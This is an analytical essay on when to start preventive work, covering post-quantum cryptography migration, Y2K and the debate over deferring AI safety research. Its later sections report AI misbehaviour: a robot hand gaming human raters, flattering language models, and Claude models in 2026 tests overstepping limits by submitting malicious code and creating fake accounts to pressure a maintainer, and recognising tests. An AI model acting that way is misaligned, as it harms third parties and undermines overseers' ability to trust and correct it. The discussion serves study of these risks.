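### The last safe start date

The *last safe start date* is the latest date on which people can begin a job and still finish in time:

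**last safe start date = deadline − shortest possible duration**

If the deadline is 12 years away and the work takes at least eight, the last safe start date is four years from now.

Uncertainty about how long the work will take, or about when the deadline will fall, makes the latest safe start date earlier. If the deadline is 12 years away and the work could take six, eight or ten years, only a start within two years is sure to be early enough. If the work takes eight years but the deadline could be 8, 12 or 16 years away, only an immediate start is sure to be early enough. If both are uncertain and all the combinations are equally likely, no start date is completely safe, because the work could take ten years and the deadline could be eight years away.

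| Start | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|
| Now | 89% |
| In 2 years | 78% |
| In 4 years | 56% |
| In 6 years | 44% |

The averages are still 12 and 8 years, but someone who plans by them and starts in four years has little better than an even chance of finishing in time. Uncertainty is a reason to start later only for people who will accept worse odds than that.

### Encryption that a quantum computer could break

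Most secure internet connections have relied on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which let two computers agree on a secret key without any earlier contact. To break them, an eavesdropper would have to solve problems such as factoring a 617-digit number, which would take ordinary computers far too long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve these problems quickly, though no publicly known machine is large enough yet.

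Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations should switch to new methods before such a machine exists, and sooner still if their data must stay secret for a long time. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* gives the rule as an inequality. Some secrets will be exposed if:

**X + Y > Z**

X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years the migration to new encryption takes, and Z is the number of years until the machine exists.

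Suppose X is 10, Y is 8 and Z is 12. A message sent in year 8, just before the migration ends, should stay secret until year 18. The machine could read it in year 12, six years too early. Every message sent with the old encryption after year 2 is exposed before its ten years are up.

The last safe start date in this example was six years ago, since 12 − 10 − 8 is −6. Starting now is still worthwhile, because each further year of delay exposes another year of messages.

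The loss is irreversible because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and keep them until a machine can decrypt them. The sender can't recall the copies or protect them by encrypting the originals again. Most security failures are easier to repair. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out that companies can remove malicious software or patch a bug once they find it, but replacing cryptography usually takes years.

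X is zero for most digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, because a forger needs the machine at the time of the forgery. With the same numbers, an organisation could wait four years before starting to replace them.

### How large a machine?

In April 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break some important public-key encryption by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. The first date has almost passed without a publicly known break, as we would expect if the chance was one in seven.

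Meanwhile, researchers have found ways to do the job with much smaller machines. Quantum computers are built from qubits, which make frequent errors, so a machine needs many of them to do the work of one reliable qubit. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA, would take 20 million qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) brought the estimate below one million under the same assumptions about the hardware. The number of qubits needed therefore fell by about 39% a year, the same rate as the cost of transistors. However, the smaller machine would take just under a week instead of eight hours.

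The estimates from 2026 are lower still.

| Published | Type of machine | Qubits to break RSA-2048 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| 2026 ("Pinnacle") | Superconducting, with more complex connections | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| March 2026 | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
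| October 2026 | Superconducting "cat" qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that the Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others and that its error correction has not been simulated extensively. It describes a larger, simpler machine as more feasible to build. The neutral-atom figures come from *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026). The figure in its title is for elliptic curves, which are easier to break than RSA-2048, and its smallest machines would be slow. Cat qubits suppress one of the two main kinds of error by design. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) doubles its estimate to about 45,000 in a less favourable case.

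The March 2026 estimate for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography was under half a million ordinary superconducting qubits and a few minutes. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that the researchers withheld the circuits and instead published a cryptographic proof of their properties. An independent team published a comparable construction in June. Public estimates may therefore lag behind what some researchers know. The estimates also show that better algorithms can shrink Z without any improvement in hardware.

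### The official deadlines

Governments have responded by setting earlier deadlines. An American executive order of 22 June 2026 requires the government to protect its most valuable data and most critical civilian systems with new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031 (Federal Register, 2026). The previous government-wide target was 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026). National security systems have their own timetable, under which new purchases must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

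Britain wants organisations to finish their highest-priority post-quantum migration work by 1 January 2031, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*. Australia aims to complete its transition by 2030, and Canada has milestones in 2031 and 2035, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare are aiming for 2029.

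Even an agency that meets the American deadline may lose secrets. A message sent with the old encryption in December 2030 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if no machine can break that encryption before December 2040.

Much of the migration has to happen in order. The US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for new methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. It took that long partly because other cryptographers needed time to try to break the candidates. One of them, SIKE, survived about five years of scrutiny before two researchers broke it in 2022 with an ordinary computer in about an hour. Now suppliers have to build the chosen methods into products, laboratories have to validate those products, and agencies have to find every place where they use the old methods. The executive order tells NIST to speed up the validation. NIST has warned that the deadlines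 "leave little margin" (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

The risk in moving early is that the new methods may turn out to be weak. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind two of NIST's main standards. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, found that the attack would currently need far more than 2^1000 operations against even the weakest versions of the standards, which is far out of reach. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue migrating, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the existing encryption.

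They also recommended combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break them all, and designing systems so that owners can quickly replace any one of them. Easier replacement shortens the next migration (Y). If the migration in the earlier example took four years instead of eight, the gap would shrink from six years to two.

### The Year 2000 bug

The deadline for fixing the Year 2000 (Y2K) bug was certain. Early programmers had saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, and most expected their programs to be obsolete before 2000. But many of those programs stayed in use, and people feared that computers all over the world would read 2000 as 1900 and fail at midnight on 31 December 1999.

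The world spent as much as $500 billion on the Y2K problem, according to the economist John Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005). The estimate for Australia was A$12 billion, though Quiggin suspected this was too high. Politicians paid little attention until the late 1990s, when it was too late for a repair that was both cheap and complete.

Very little failed. The worst failure Quiggin reports in Australia or New Zealand was a bus-ticket machine that printed the wrong date. An American spy satellite stopped working for a few days, according to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*.

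Quiggin argued that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted, because those who had prepared little fared about as well as those who had prepared more. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. A British organisation advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year, but those countries had no serious trouble. Unprepared small businesses and schools also had few problems. Quiggin concluded that governments and companies should have repaired their critical systems thoroughly and fixed most of the others only if they failed.

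Quiggin thought they could have known this in 1999. *An echo of Y2K* (2009) also notes that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical systems had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero.

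That estimate was reasonable but less certain than it sounds. Even if the true risk was high enough to cause an average of three critical failures in a year like 1999, there was a 5% chance of seeing none. At that level of risk, Gartner's ratio would imply five or six critical failures in 2000. That might be reason enough to keep repairing an air traffic control system.

### Did the repairs prevent anything?

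Defenders of the spending said that unprepared countries depended less on computers. The market research company IDC had estimated that exaggerated fears cost $70 billion worldwide, a much smaller share of the spending than Quiggin believed was wasted. According to Barton in the New Zealand Herald, Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, objected that IDC was relying on examples such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam. Quiggin replied that lower dependence on computers could not explain Italy, where they were everywhere, and that countries with older systems should have had more trouble.

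Another reply is that Italy benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Its banks and offices used many of the same operating systems and commercial programs as American ones, and suppliers had already corrected these for all their customers. Quiggin answered that shared repairs could not have helped much if, as officials had claimed, people needed to check vast numbers of individual devices. And if waiting for others worked for Italy, Australia could have waited too.

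This is a good argument against much of Australia's local checking. It doesn't show that the suppliers' repairs were wasteful, because countries could not all have waited for someone else to make them. Italy had also done some work on its critical systems, so its experience doesn't show what would have happened with no repairs at all.

Some failures also went unreported. In surveys before the New Year, over 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K problems, but the public heard of almost none. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion gave this as one reason that so few failures came to light among small businesses. Quiggin thought it showed that companies could fix such problems quickly after they happened. Both may be right, in which case the bug was common but usually cheap to repair.

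The work may have had other benefits. Quiggin accepted that it brought some, and Rankin (2000) argued in *Rankin On Thursday* that the benefits of the repairs exceeded their cost.

### When a date is a real deadline

A deadline is real when finishing late does damage that people cannot easily repair, and this can differ between systems within one organisation. The Y2K date was certain, but it wasn't a real deadline for many systems. If a payroll program printed "1900" on a payslip, someone could correct it the next week. The arrival date of a code-breaking quantum computer is uncertain, but once the machine has decrypted a recorded message, nobody can make that message secret again.

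Some data, for example, must stay secret for only a year. If the migration takes eight years and a machine arrives in 12, the organisation can wait three years before starting on the systems that handle only this data. NIST's guidance likewise tells agencies to start with data that is especially sensitive or must stay secret for a long time.

Organisations could also test for the Y2K bug in advance by setting the clock forward on a copy of a system. There is no equivalent test for when a quantum computer will arrive, and a government that built one might keep it secret.

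### Judging prevention afterwards

In *The last word on Y2K*, Brian Arthur (2000) told a story about a German town that hired rat preventers before the year 1000. When no rats appeared, the town's leaders complained that they had paid a great deal to stop rats that didn't exist.

In a country that repaired its computers, a quiet New Year is weak evidence about whether the danger was real, because we would expect one either way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would fail badly, and a 95% chance that repairs would prevent those failures. After a quiet New Year, their estimate of the chance that the danger was real should fall only to 49%.

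A New Year without serious failures in an unprepared country is much stronger evidence that the danger was not real. If a real danger would have caused serious failures there 80% of the time, the chance that it was real falls to 17%. But if the country used shared software that others had already repaired, and this cut the chance of serious failures from 80% to 20%, the chance that the danger was real falls only to 44%. The dispute over Italy is therefore largely about how much of its protection came from repairs made abroad.

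Few people had a reason to find out whether the repairs were worth their cost. Managers who argued against repairs risked blame, and in the United States a lawsuit, if anything failed, while those who overspent could credit the repairs when nothing went wrong. Quiggin found that neither Australia nor the United States had published a serious comparison of costs and benefits.

Managers responsible for encryption face similar incentives, and some of the people urging them to hurry are selling the replacement. The results will be even harder to judge than those of the Y2K repairs, because decrypting a recorded message leaves no trace on the sender's computers.

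## The argument for deferring AI safety work, and the replies

Nobody knows how long people have to make advanced AI safe, or how long the work will take. The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case for leaving most of the work until later. He debated AI risk for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the problem.

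### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson made the argument in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, and again in the 2022 essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. It has three premises: controlling a system usually requires knowing its details, money saved now will buy more analysis later, and problems appear gradually enough to deal with as they come.

Engineers go through a nuclear power plant's design asking what would happen if this pipe burst or that strut broke, and then change the design. They prepare for many accidents that never happen, but they need a particular, detailed design to work from. With cars, problems appear gradually and each crash harms only a few people, so society could wait for real crashes before working out how to prevent them.

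Hanson asked the interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of preventing nuclear war or social media addiction. Those people would have known too little to help, so it would have been far too early to found a research field for the purpose. In 2019, Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

Hanson still wanted some people to know enough about the subject to notice when the work should begin, and thought that 10 to 100 might be enough. They could keep a list of the problems AI still couldn't solve and warn others as the list got shorter. Hanson feared that too many early warnings might lead the public to stop listening, as it has with enthusiasts who have been announcing the age of space colonisation for 50 years.

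AI has advanced much faster than Hanson expected, so his argument for waiting now applies to less safety work. Even in 2019, he thought it was a good time to work on problems people could already see, such as faked videos and automated hacking. Companies now run AI systems whose failures researchers can study directly, so by his reasoning, work on those failures should not wait. The remaining dispute is about dangers from systems that nobody has built yet.

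### Gradual progress or sudden jumps

Hanson accepts that the argument fails if AI advances in large, sudden jumps. Yudkowsky described a world where computers improve slowly until one system unexpectedly becomes able to overpower everyone else. People couldn't correct their mistakes afterwards, and because they couldn't predict the date, they would have to prepare early.

Suppose the average forecast for such a system is 200 years from now. If the system depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance of it arriving is 0.5% a year, or about 9.5% over the next 20 years. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, the forecast might be off by only 10% either way. The system would then arrive in 180 to 220 years, and the chance of it arriving in the next 20 would be close to zero. In the earlier $1 billion example, starting at once was better than waiting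 if the yearly danger was above 0.23%. By that rule, people should start at once in the first case and wait in the second, although the average forecast is the same.

Hanson's evidence for gradual progress is the history of innovation, in which most of the improvement in a technology comes from many small advances. Citations follow a similar pattern in every academic field, with the few most-cited papers receiving a fairly small share of the total. The Go-playing program AlphaGo looked like a jump when people plotted progress against time, but not against computing power. Hanson would reconsider if a better design alone could make an AI system 10 or 100 times as good as its rivals, instead of 10% better.

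Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to the interview in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019). He argued that a field can progress by small steps and still surprise everyone. Citations are as widely spread in mathematics as in other fields, yet mathematicians failed for about a century to prove the Poincaré conjecture, until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on ideas from the 1980s, but nobody had known whether those ideas were on the right track or how many steps remained.

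Byrnes also argued that gradual progress could end in disaster. AI might cause worse accidents every year for a decade or two, while each proposed remedy either failed or made the systems less useful. Some developers would then keep building stronger systems without a remedy. If AGI takes 20 years and making it safe takes 25, researchers who start now will finish five years late, and those who wait ten years for clearer evidence will finish 15 years late. Hanson's argument therefore assumes both that progress will be gradual and that people can solve the problems as fast as they appear.

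Even the gradual change Hanson expects may not leave much time. In a later essay quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expected a transition of roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every 15 years. That is slower than an overnight jump, but NIST took eight years just to choose the first new encryption standards.

### Ord's advice on what to do first

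In 2014, Ord also favoured leaving much of the work until later, but wanted people to start preparing immediately. Ord based this advice on five considerations.

| Consideration | Example | Favours working |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | A researcher spends ten years on a danger that turns out not to matter | Later |
| Course setting | A field learns early that it is training the wrong specialists | Earlier |
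| Self-improvement | A student takes a degree at the start of a career | Earlier |
| Growth | Supporters recruit others, who recruit more | Earlier |
| Serial depth | Research has to go through many stages in order | Earlier |

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested that it required starting only a couple of years ahead.

Skills, money, influence and supporters are useful whichever danger turns out to matter, so Ord advised building these first and doing most of the specific research later. An early hour of specific research could be worth less than a tenth of a later one, but Ord thought an early hour spent on recruitment or on changing the field's direction could be worth ten times as much as that later hour. If both figures are right, the choice between these two uses could change the value of an early hour a hundredfold.

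These estimates assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. With less time, both effects are smaller, which weakens the case for postponing research and the case for recruiting first. If the value of specific research grows at a constant percentage rate and increases tenfold in 25 years, it increases only about 1.6-fold in five. A movement that grows 20% a year becomes about 100 times as large in 25 years but only about 2.5 times as large in five.

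Ord also wanted some early research, partly to check whether the danger was real and partly because a field with no results would struggle to attract people. A reader who commented on the essay went further, arguing that researchers can learn some things only by trying to solve a problem, not by planning. Another reader added that early work matters most if AI arrives soon, because few other people will have started by then. Owen Cotton-Barratt has turned a similar idea into a calculation.

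### Leaving the work until the last minute

*"Endgame safety" for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) discusses safety work done just before, or even after, anyone runs AI that could permanently escape control. Byrnes accepts that some work has to wait until then, since nobody can check AGI's code for mistakes before the code exists, and that researchers will then have real systems to test. But he denies that this justifies moving effort away from research today.

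One reason to start now is that early work adds to later work. Researchers who work for the next ten years can carry on afterwards, so deferral loses ten years of their work. Hanson partly answers this by pointing out that a donor who waits can pay for more research later. But researchers can't save up this year's working hours. Money invested at 3% for five years grows by only 16%, and it buys more research only if there are suitable people to hire. Byrnes expects that rapid hiring at the end would bring in less able people, or people who still needed training. Research done now also trains the people whom later funders will want to hire.

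Conceptual research can also take years, and persuading others of its conclusions can take longer, especially when they are surprising. Scientists came to accept evolution and plate tectonics partly because the remaining opponents died and a new generation replaced them.

Surveys of AI researchers show a similar slow change. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, according to Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). In earlier surveys in the same series, the share was about half in 2016 and 69% in summer 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. So researchers have not stopped listening, which Hanson feared the public might do. But the surveys can't show how much of the change came from early arguments and how much from watching AI improve.

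Early findings can also influence which kind of AI people build, though developers may not adopt a safer design even when research offers one. People can abandon a risky design more easily when it is decades from completion than when anyone can download working code. In 2016 Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley studied systems that are uncertain about what people want. Such a system has a reason to let people switch it off, because they may know better than it does. To use this idea, developers would have had to rethink how they train AI, and the leading companies built their systems in other ways.

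Byrnes expects the final period to be rushed because each developer will fear that a less careful rival is about to release AGI. Researchers can also see a failure without knowing how to fix it. If a system deceives people, for example, an attempted fix may only teach it to avoid getting caught. The solution may be to start again with a different design, which nobody would have time to do.

Early safety research still needs some progress in AI. A reader who agreed with Byrnes thought that safety research would eventually have stalled if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years, but that the field was still far from this limit.

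### Could people regain control?

Waiting for problems to appear is much riskier if a loss of control over AI would be permanent, as Byrnes and others fear.

Hanson answers that society already deals with similar risks through competition and legal liability. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a company or army could do more damage, but people can also take over companies and armies, and owners and governments have ways to prevent such takeovers. One company's loss of control would not necessarily endanger others. Where it could, as with cars and aircraft, the law can require owners to pay for the damage and buy insurance.

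Armies are not a very reassuring example. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 attempted coups since 1950, about half of them successful. Hanson could reply that other countries survived these coups because no army was strong enough to conquer them all. The same protection applies to AI only if no system becomes much stronger than the rest and the systems don't join forces against people. Yudkowsky expects advanced AIs to join forces, which Hanson finds implausible.

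Insurance works for accidents small enough for an insurer to cover. No insurer could pay after a catastrophe that destroyed most of the economy, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to make a claim. Hanson's answer to the fear of permanent loss therefore depends on the same assumption as the rest of the argument, that AI will improve gradually and in many places at once.

### What became of the early research

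The most widely used result of early safety research is probably learning from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train AI to do tasks that are hard to define in code. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. The program learned to predict their choices and used those predictions to train the robot. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip.

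OpenAI later used this approach to make language models follow instructions. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in a similar way.

The early experiments also showed a weakness of training on people's approval, which is that it rewards whatever looks good to them. Researchers tried to teach a robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand sometimes learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping. Language models trained on human feedback often flatter their users for much the same reason, and researchers have not fully solved the problem.

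Both sides can cite this case. The researchers began years before anyone needed the method for a product, but they experimented on working systems, as Hanson recommends. Companies might also have invented the method themselves, because it improved their products. The method probably drew more money into AI development by helping to make ChatGPT popular, and so left less time for other safety research.

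MIRI's mathematical programme had less influence. Its researchers wanted to understand how an ideal reasoner would behave before anyone built a powerful one. They asked, for example, how it should judge the probability of a mathematical statement it had not yet proved, and how it should reason about choices it was not going to make. MIRI published a well-regarded answer to the first question in 2016. A series of talks and workshops produced new ideas on the second, according to notes from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford.

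Language models then became powerful through larger neural networks and more training data, and developers found little use for this theory. In 2020 MIRI announced that a separate line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In 2024 it said that safety research, including its own, had gone too slowly, and that it would focus on persuading governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.

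The nearsightedness Ord describes explains part of this, because MIRI worked on an abstract problem before anyone knew what powerful AI would look like. But MIRI still considers the problem hard and now wants more time for people to solve it. It did not conclude that it should have waited. The mathematics may also have value outside AI. Hanson thought researchers worried about AI had usefully extended decision theory, the study of how to choose well.

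Two programmes are too few to show how often early research succeeds, but they suggest that early work is more likely to apply to later systems when researchers can test it on similar ones.

### Two older attempts to prevent a danger

In 2015 Katja Grace, then a researcher at MIRI, investigated two cases that people often cite as successes of early action. One was the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. The other was the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms.

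Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered nuclear fission and 11 years before the first atomic bomb. The British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. The patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military, and MIRI's *New report: "Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons"* (2015), a summary of Grace's findings, says it is unclear which of the two Szilárd wanted.

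Szilárd had more success after the discovery of fission in 1938, when many physicists agreed to withhold sensitive results. The secrecy largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing a paper. His paper led several countries to start weapons programmes. The secrecy probably slowed Germany's programme, though Germany was far behind for other reasons. In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were possible. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it does not seem to have caused the American programme to speed up later.

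Hanson's example of the year 1000 therefore doesn't apply to every early warning. Szilárd correctly foresaw the danger with very little evidence. But the earliest action achieved almost nothing, and later ones achieved more because other physicists could by then see the danger too.

The Asilomar conference dealt with a near-term danger. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals with DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg dropped a plan to put the combined DNA into living bacteria after a colleague objected. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to pause some of these experiments, and all of them did. The conference ended the pause and recommended safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of its funding.

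*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found almost no sign that the conference's participants were preparing for distant dangers. One organiser, David Baltimore, recalled spending little time on anything more than five years away. The dangers the participants considered turned out to be almost non-existent, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. Scientists still disagree about whether they should have known at the time how small the dangers were. The lasting benefit was better general safety in laboratories, which would have been worth having even without those dangers.

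It is also unclear whether the rules would have prevented a real disaster. Grace gives the example of dangerous organisms that escape about once a month, and precautions that halve that rate. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm. If the first escape would destroy civilisation, the precautions delay the disaster by only about a month on average.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause their own research when a danger looks immediate, but it doesn't show that anyone can usefully prepare 15 years ahead. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looks for cases in which people acted that early against an unfamiliar danger, with little support from leading scientists. It lists only a few, and calls Szilárd's patent a reasonably good one. The list may be short because early action usually fails or because people rarely try it, and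 the examples alone can't show which.

### Did the break-ins of 2026 give enough warning?

In 2026 AI models broke into real computer systems during safety tests, which gives some evidence about whether problems appear in time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests with their usual safeguards off. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

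In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended limits in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute reported that in one of these runs, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

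This partly fits Hanson's picture. The failures appeared before AI had caused a catastrophe, and researchers have detailed records of them to study. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute repeated its scenario. But the models also wrote more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse in a situation they treated as real.

Other details support Byrnes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in the models in documents it published with earlier models, but had not fixed them.

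One of the break-ins, in January, also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed it. Staff found the missing records in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Even after people discover a failure, they can disagree about its cause. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show that the models had the wrong goals. It later backed away from this position, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

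A more serious worry is that some problems might not show up in tests at all. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of Anthropic's models helping to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. It acknowledges that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

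METR published its assessment of that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but did not remove anything.

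If the tests are weak, a clean result is only slightly reassuring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that the tests would find such a fault half the time. After a clean result, the chance is still about 5%.

Weak measurement would also undermine Hanson's proposal to wait and watch for signs that it is time to start. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from AI that speeds up its own development. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data this time. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

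Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four cases had tried to hide what they were doing. The break-ins are therefore evidence that people can discover open misbehaviour, sometimes only after months, but they are little evidence of whether the same checks would catch a model that tried to hide its actions.

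## Models of when to spend on AI safety and how long to delay AI

Several researchers have turned arguments like these into formulas. Some worked out how fast to spend on AI safety if nothing can change when AGI arrives, and others worked out how long to delay AGI if safety improves at a given rate.

### Preparing for early AI or late AI

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared the value of doing a little extra work now to prepare for "early" AI with the value of doing it for "late" AI. "Early" meant roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and "late" meant 20 to 70 years away. Late AI seemed much more likely, but people would also have far longer to prepare for it.

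The comparison depends on how quickly the value of extra work falls as more is done. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, solving it might take ten years of one researcher's time or ten thousand. Cotton-Barratt therefore assumed that each tenfold increase in total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work. So the value of one more researcher-year is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work the problem will receive.

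The value of early-AI work, divided by the value of late-AI work, is then:

**p × n × r**

- p is the chance of early AI divided by the chance of late AI
- n is how well aimed today's work on early AI is, relative to today's work on late AI
- r is how many times more work late AI will receive in total

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave Cotton-Barratt estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early AI was worth about three times as much as work on late AI, even though late AI was between four and five times as likely.

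This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed the opposite, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Adding 1% to the work done so far then adds 1% to the total at every later date. Because a 1% increase always adds the same amount to the chance of success, the value of extra work today depends on how much people have already done, not on when the AI arrives or how crowded the field is by then. Extra work is worth more in a small field, because one more person increases the total by a larger percentage.

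Suppose people have done 10 researcher-years of work on early AI and 30 on late AI, and these totals will reach 100 and 1,000 by the time the work is needed. The first model compares an extra researcher-year with the eventual totals, so it adds 1% for early AI and 0.1% for late AI, a ratio of ten. The second model compares it with the work done so far, so it adds 10% for early AI and 3.3% for late AI, a ratio of three.

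The median estimate of how much more past work there had been on late AI was also three. The second model gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on late AI is worth about one and a half times as much. It leaves out n because it counts only the work that today's work attracts. Replacing ten with three and dropping the factor of 1.5 accounts for the whole fivefold difference between the models.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between them, and concluded only that neither kind of work was hugely better than the other and that the possibility of early AI might be getting too little attention. One reason could be that people dislike looking foolish. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving early, the people who prepare for that will seem to have wasted their time in 99 cases out of 100.

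The estimates varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest figure for each input and 153 with the highest. The result also depends on the assumption about diminishing returns. If the value of extra work fell with the square root of the total instead of the total itself, the median estimates would give 1.04, and the two kinds of work would be about equally valuable.

Early AI also seems much more likely now than it did in 2015. If it were as likely as late AI and nothing else had changed, both models would favour early work, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. But many more people now work on the safety of existing systems, which makes early work less scarce and lowers both ratios.

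### How fast to spend the money

Funders can invest their money and spend it later, so they have to decide how much to spend each year. In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model to find the spending plan with the best chance of AGI going well. In the model, a single funder starts with $4 billion and each year can save money, spend it on research, or spend it on influence, which means gaining some control over how companies and governments develop AI.

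Money that the funder saves grows by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. Cook and Corlouer assumed that spending has strongly diminishing returns:

**yearly change in research = (yearly spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research**

Doubling the research budget therefore produces only 23% more new research. The 3% represents findings that go out of date. Influence loses value much faster, halving in under three years, and it gets more expensive as other groups compete for it.

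In Cook and Corlouer's model, research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Cook and Corlouer weighted the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives that year, and searched for the plan with the highest total.

They estimated that funders concerned about AI risk were spending at most 3% of their capital a year. The best plans involved spending much more. The table gives the approximate share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

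| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

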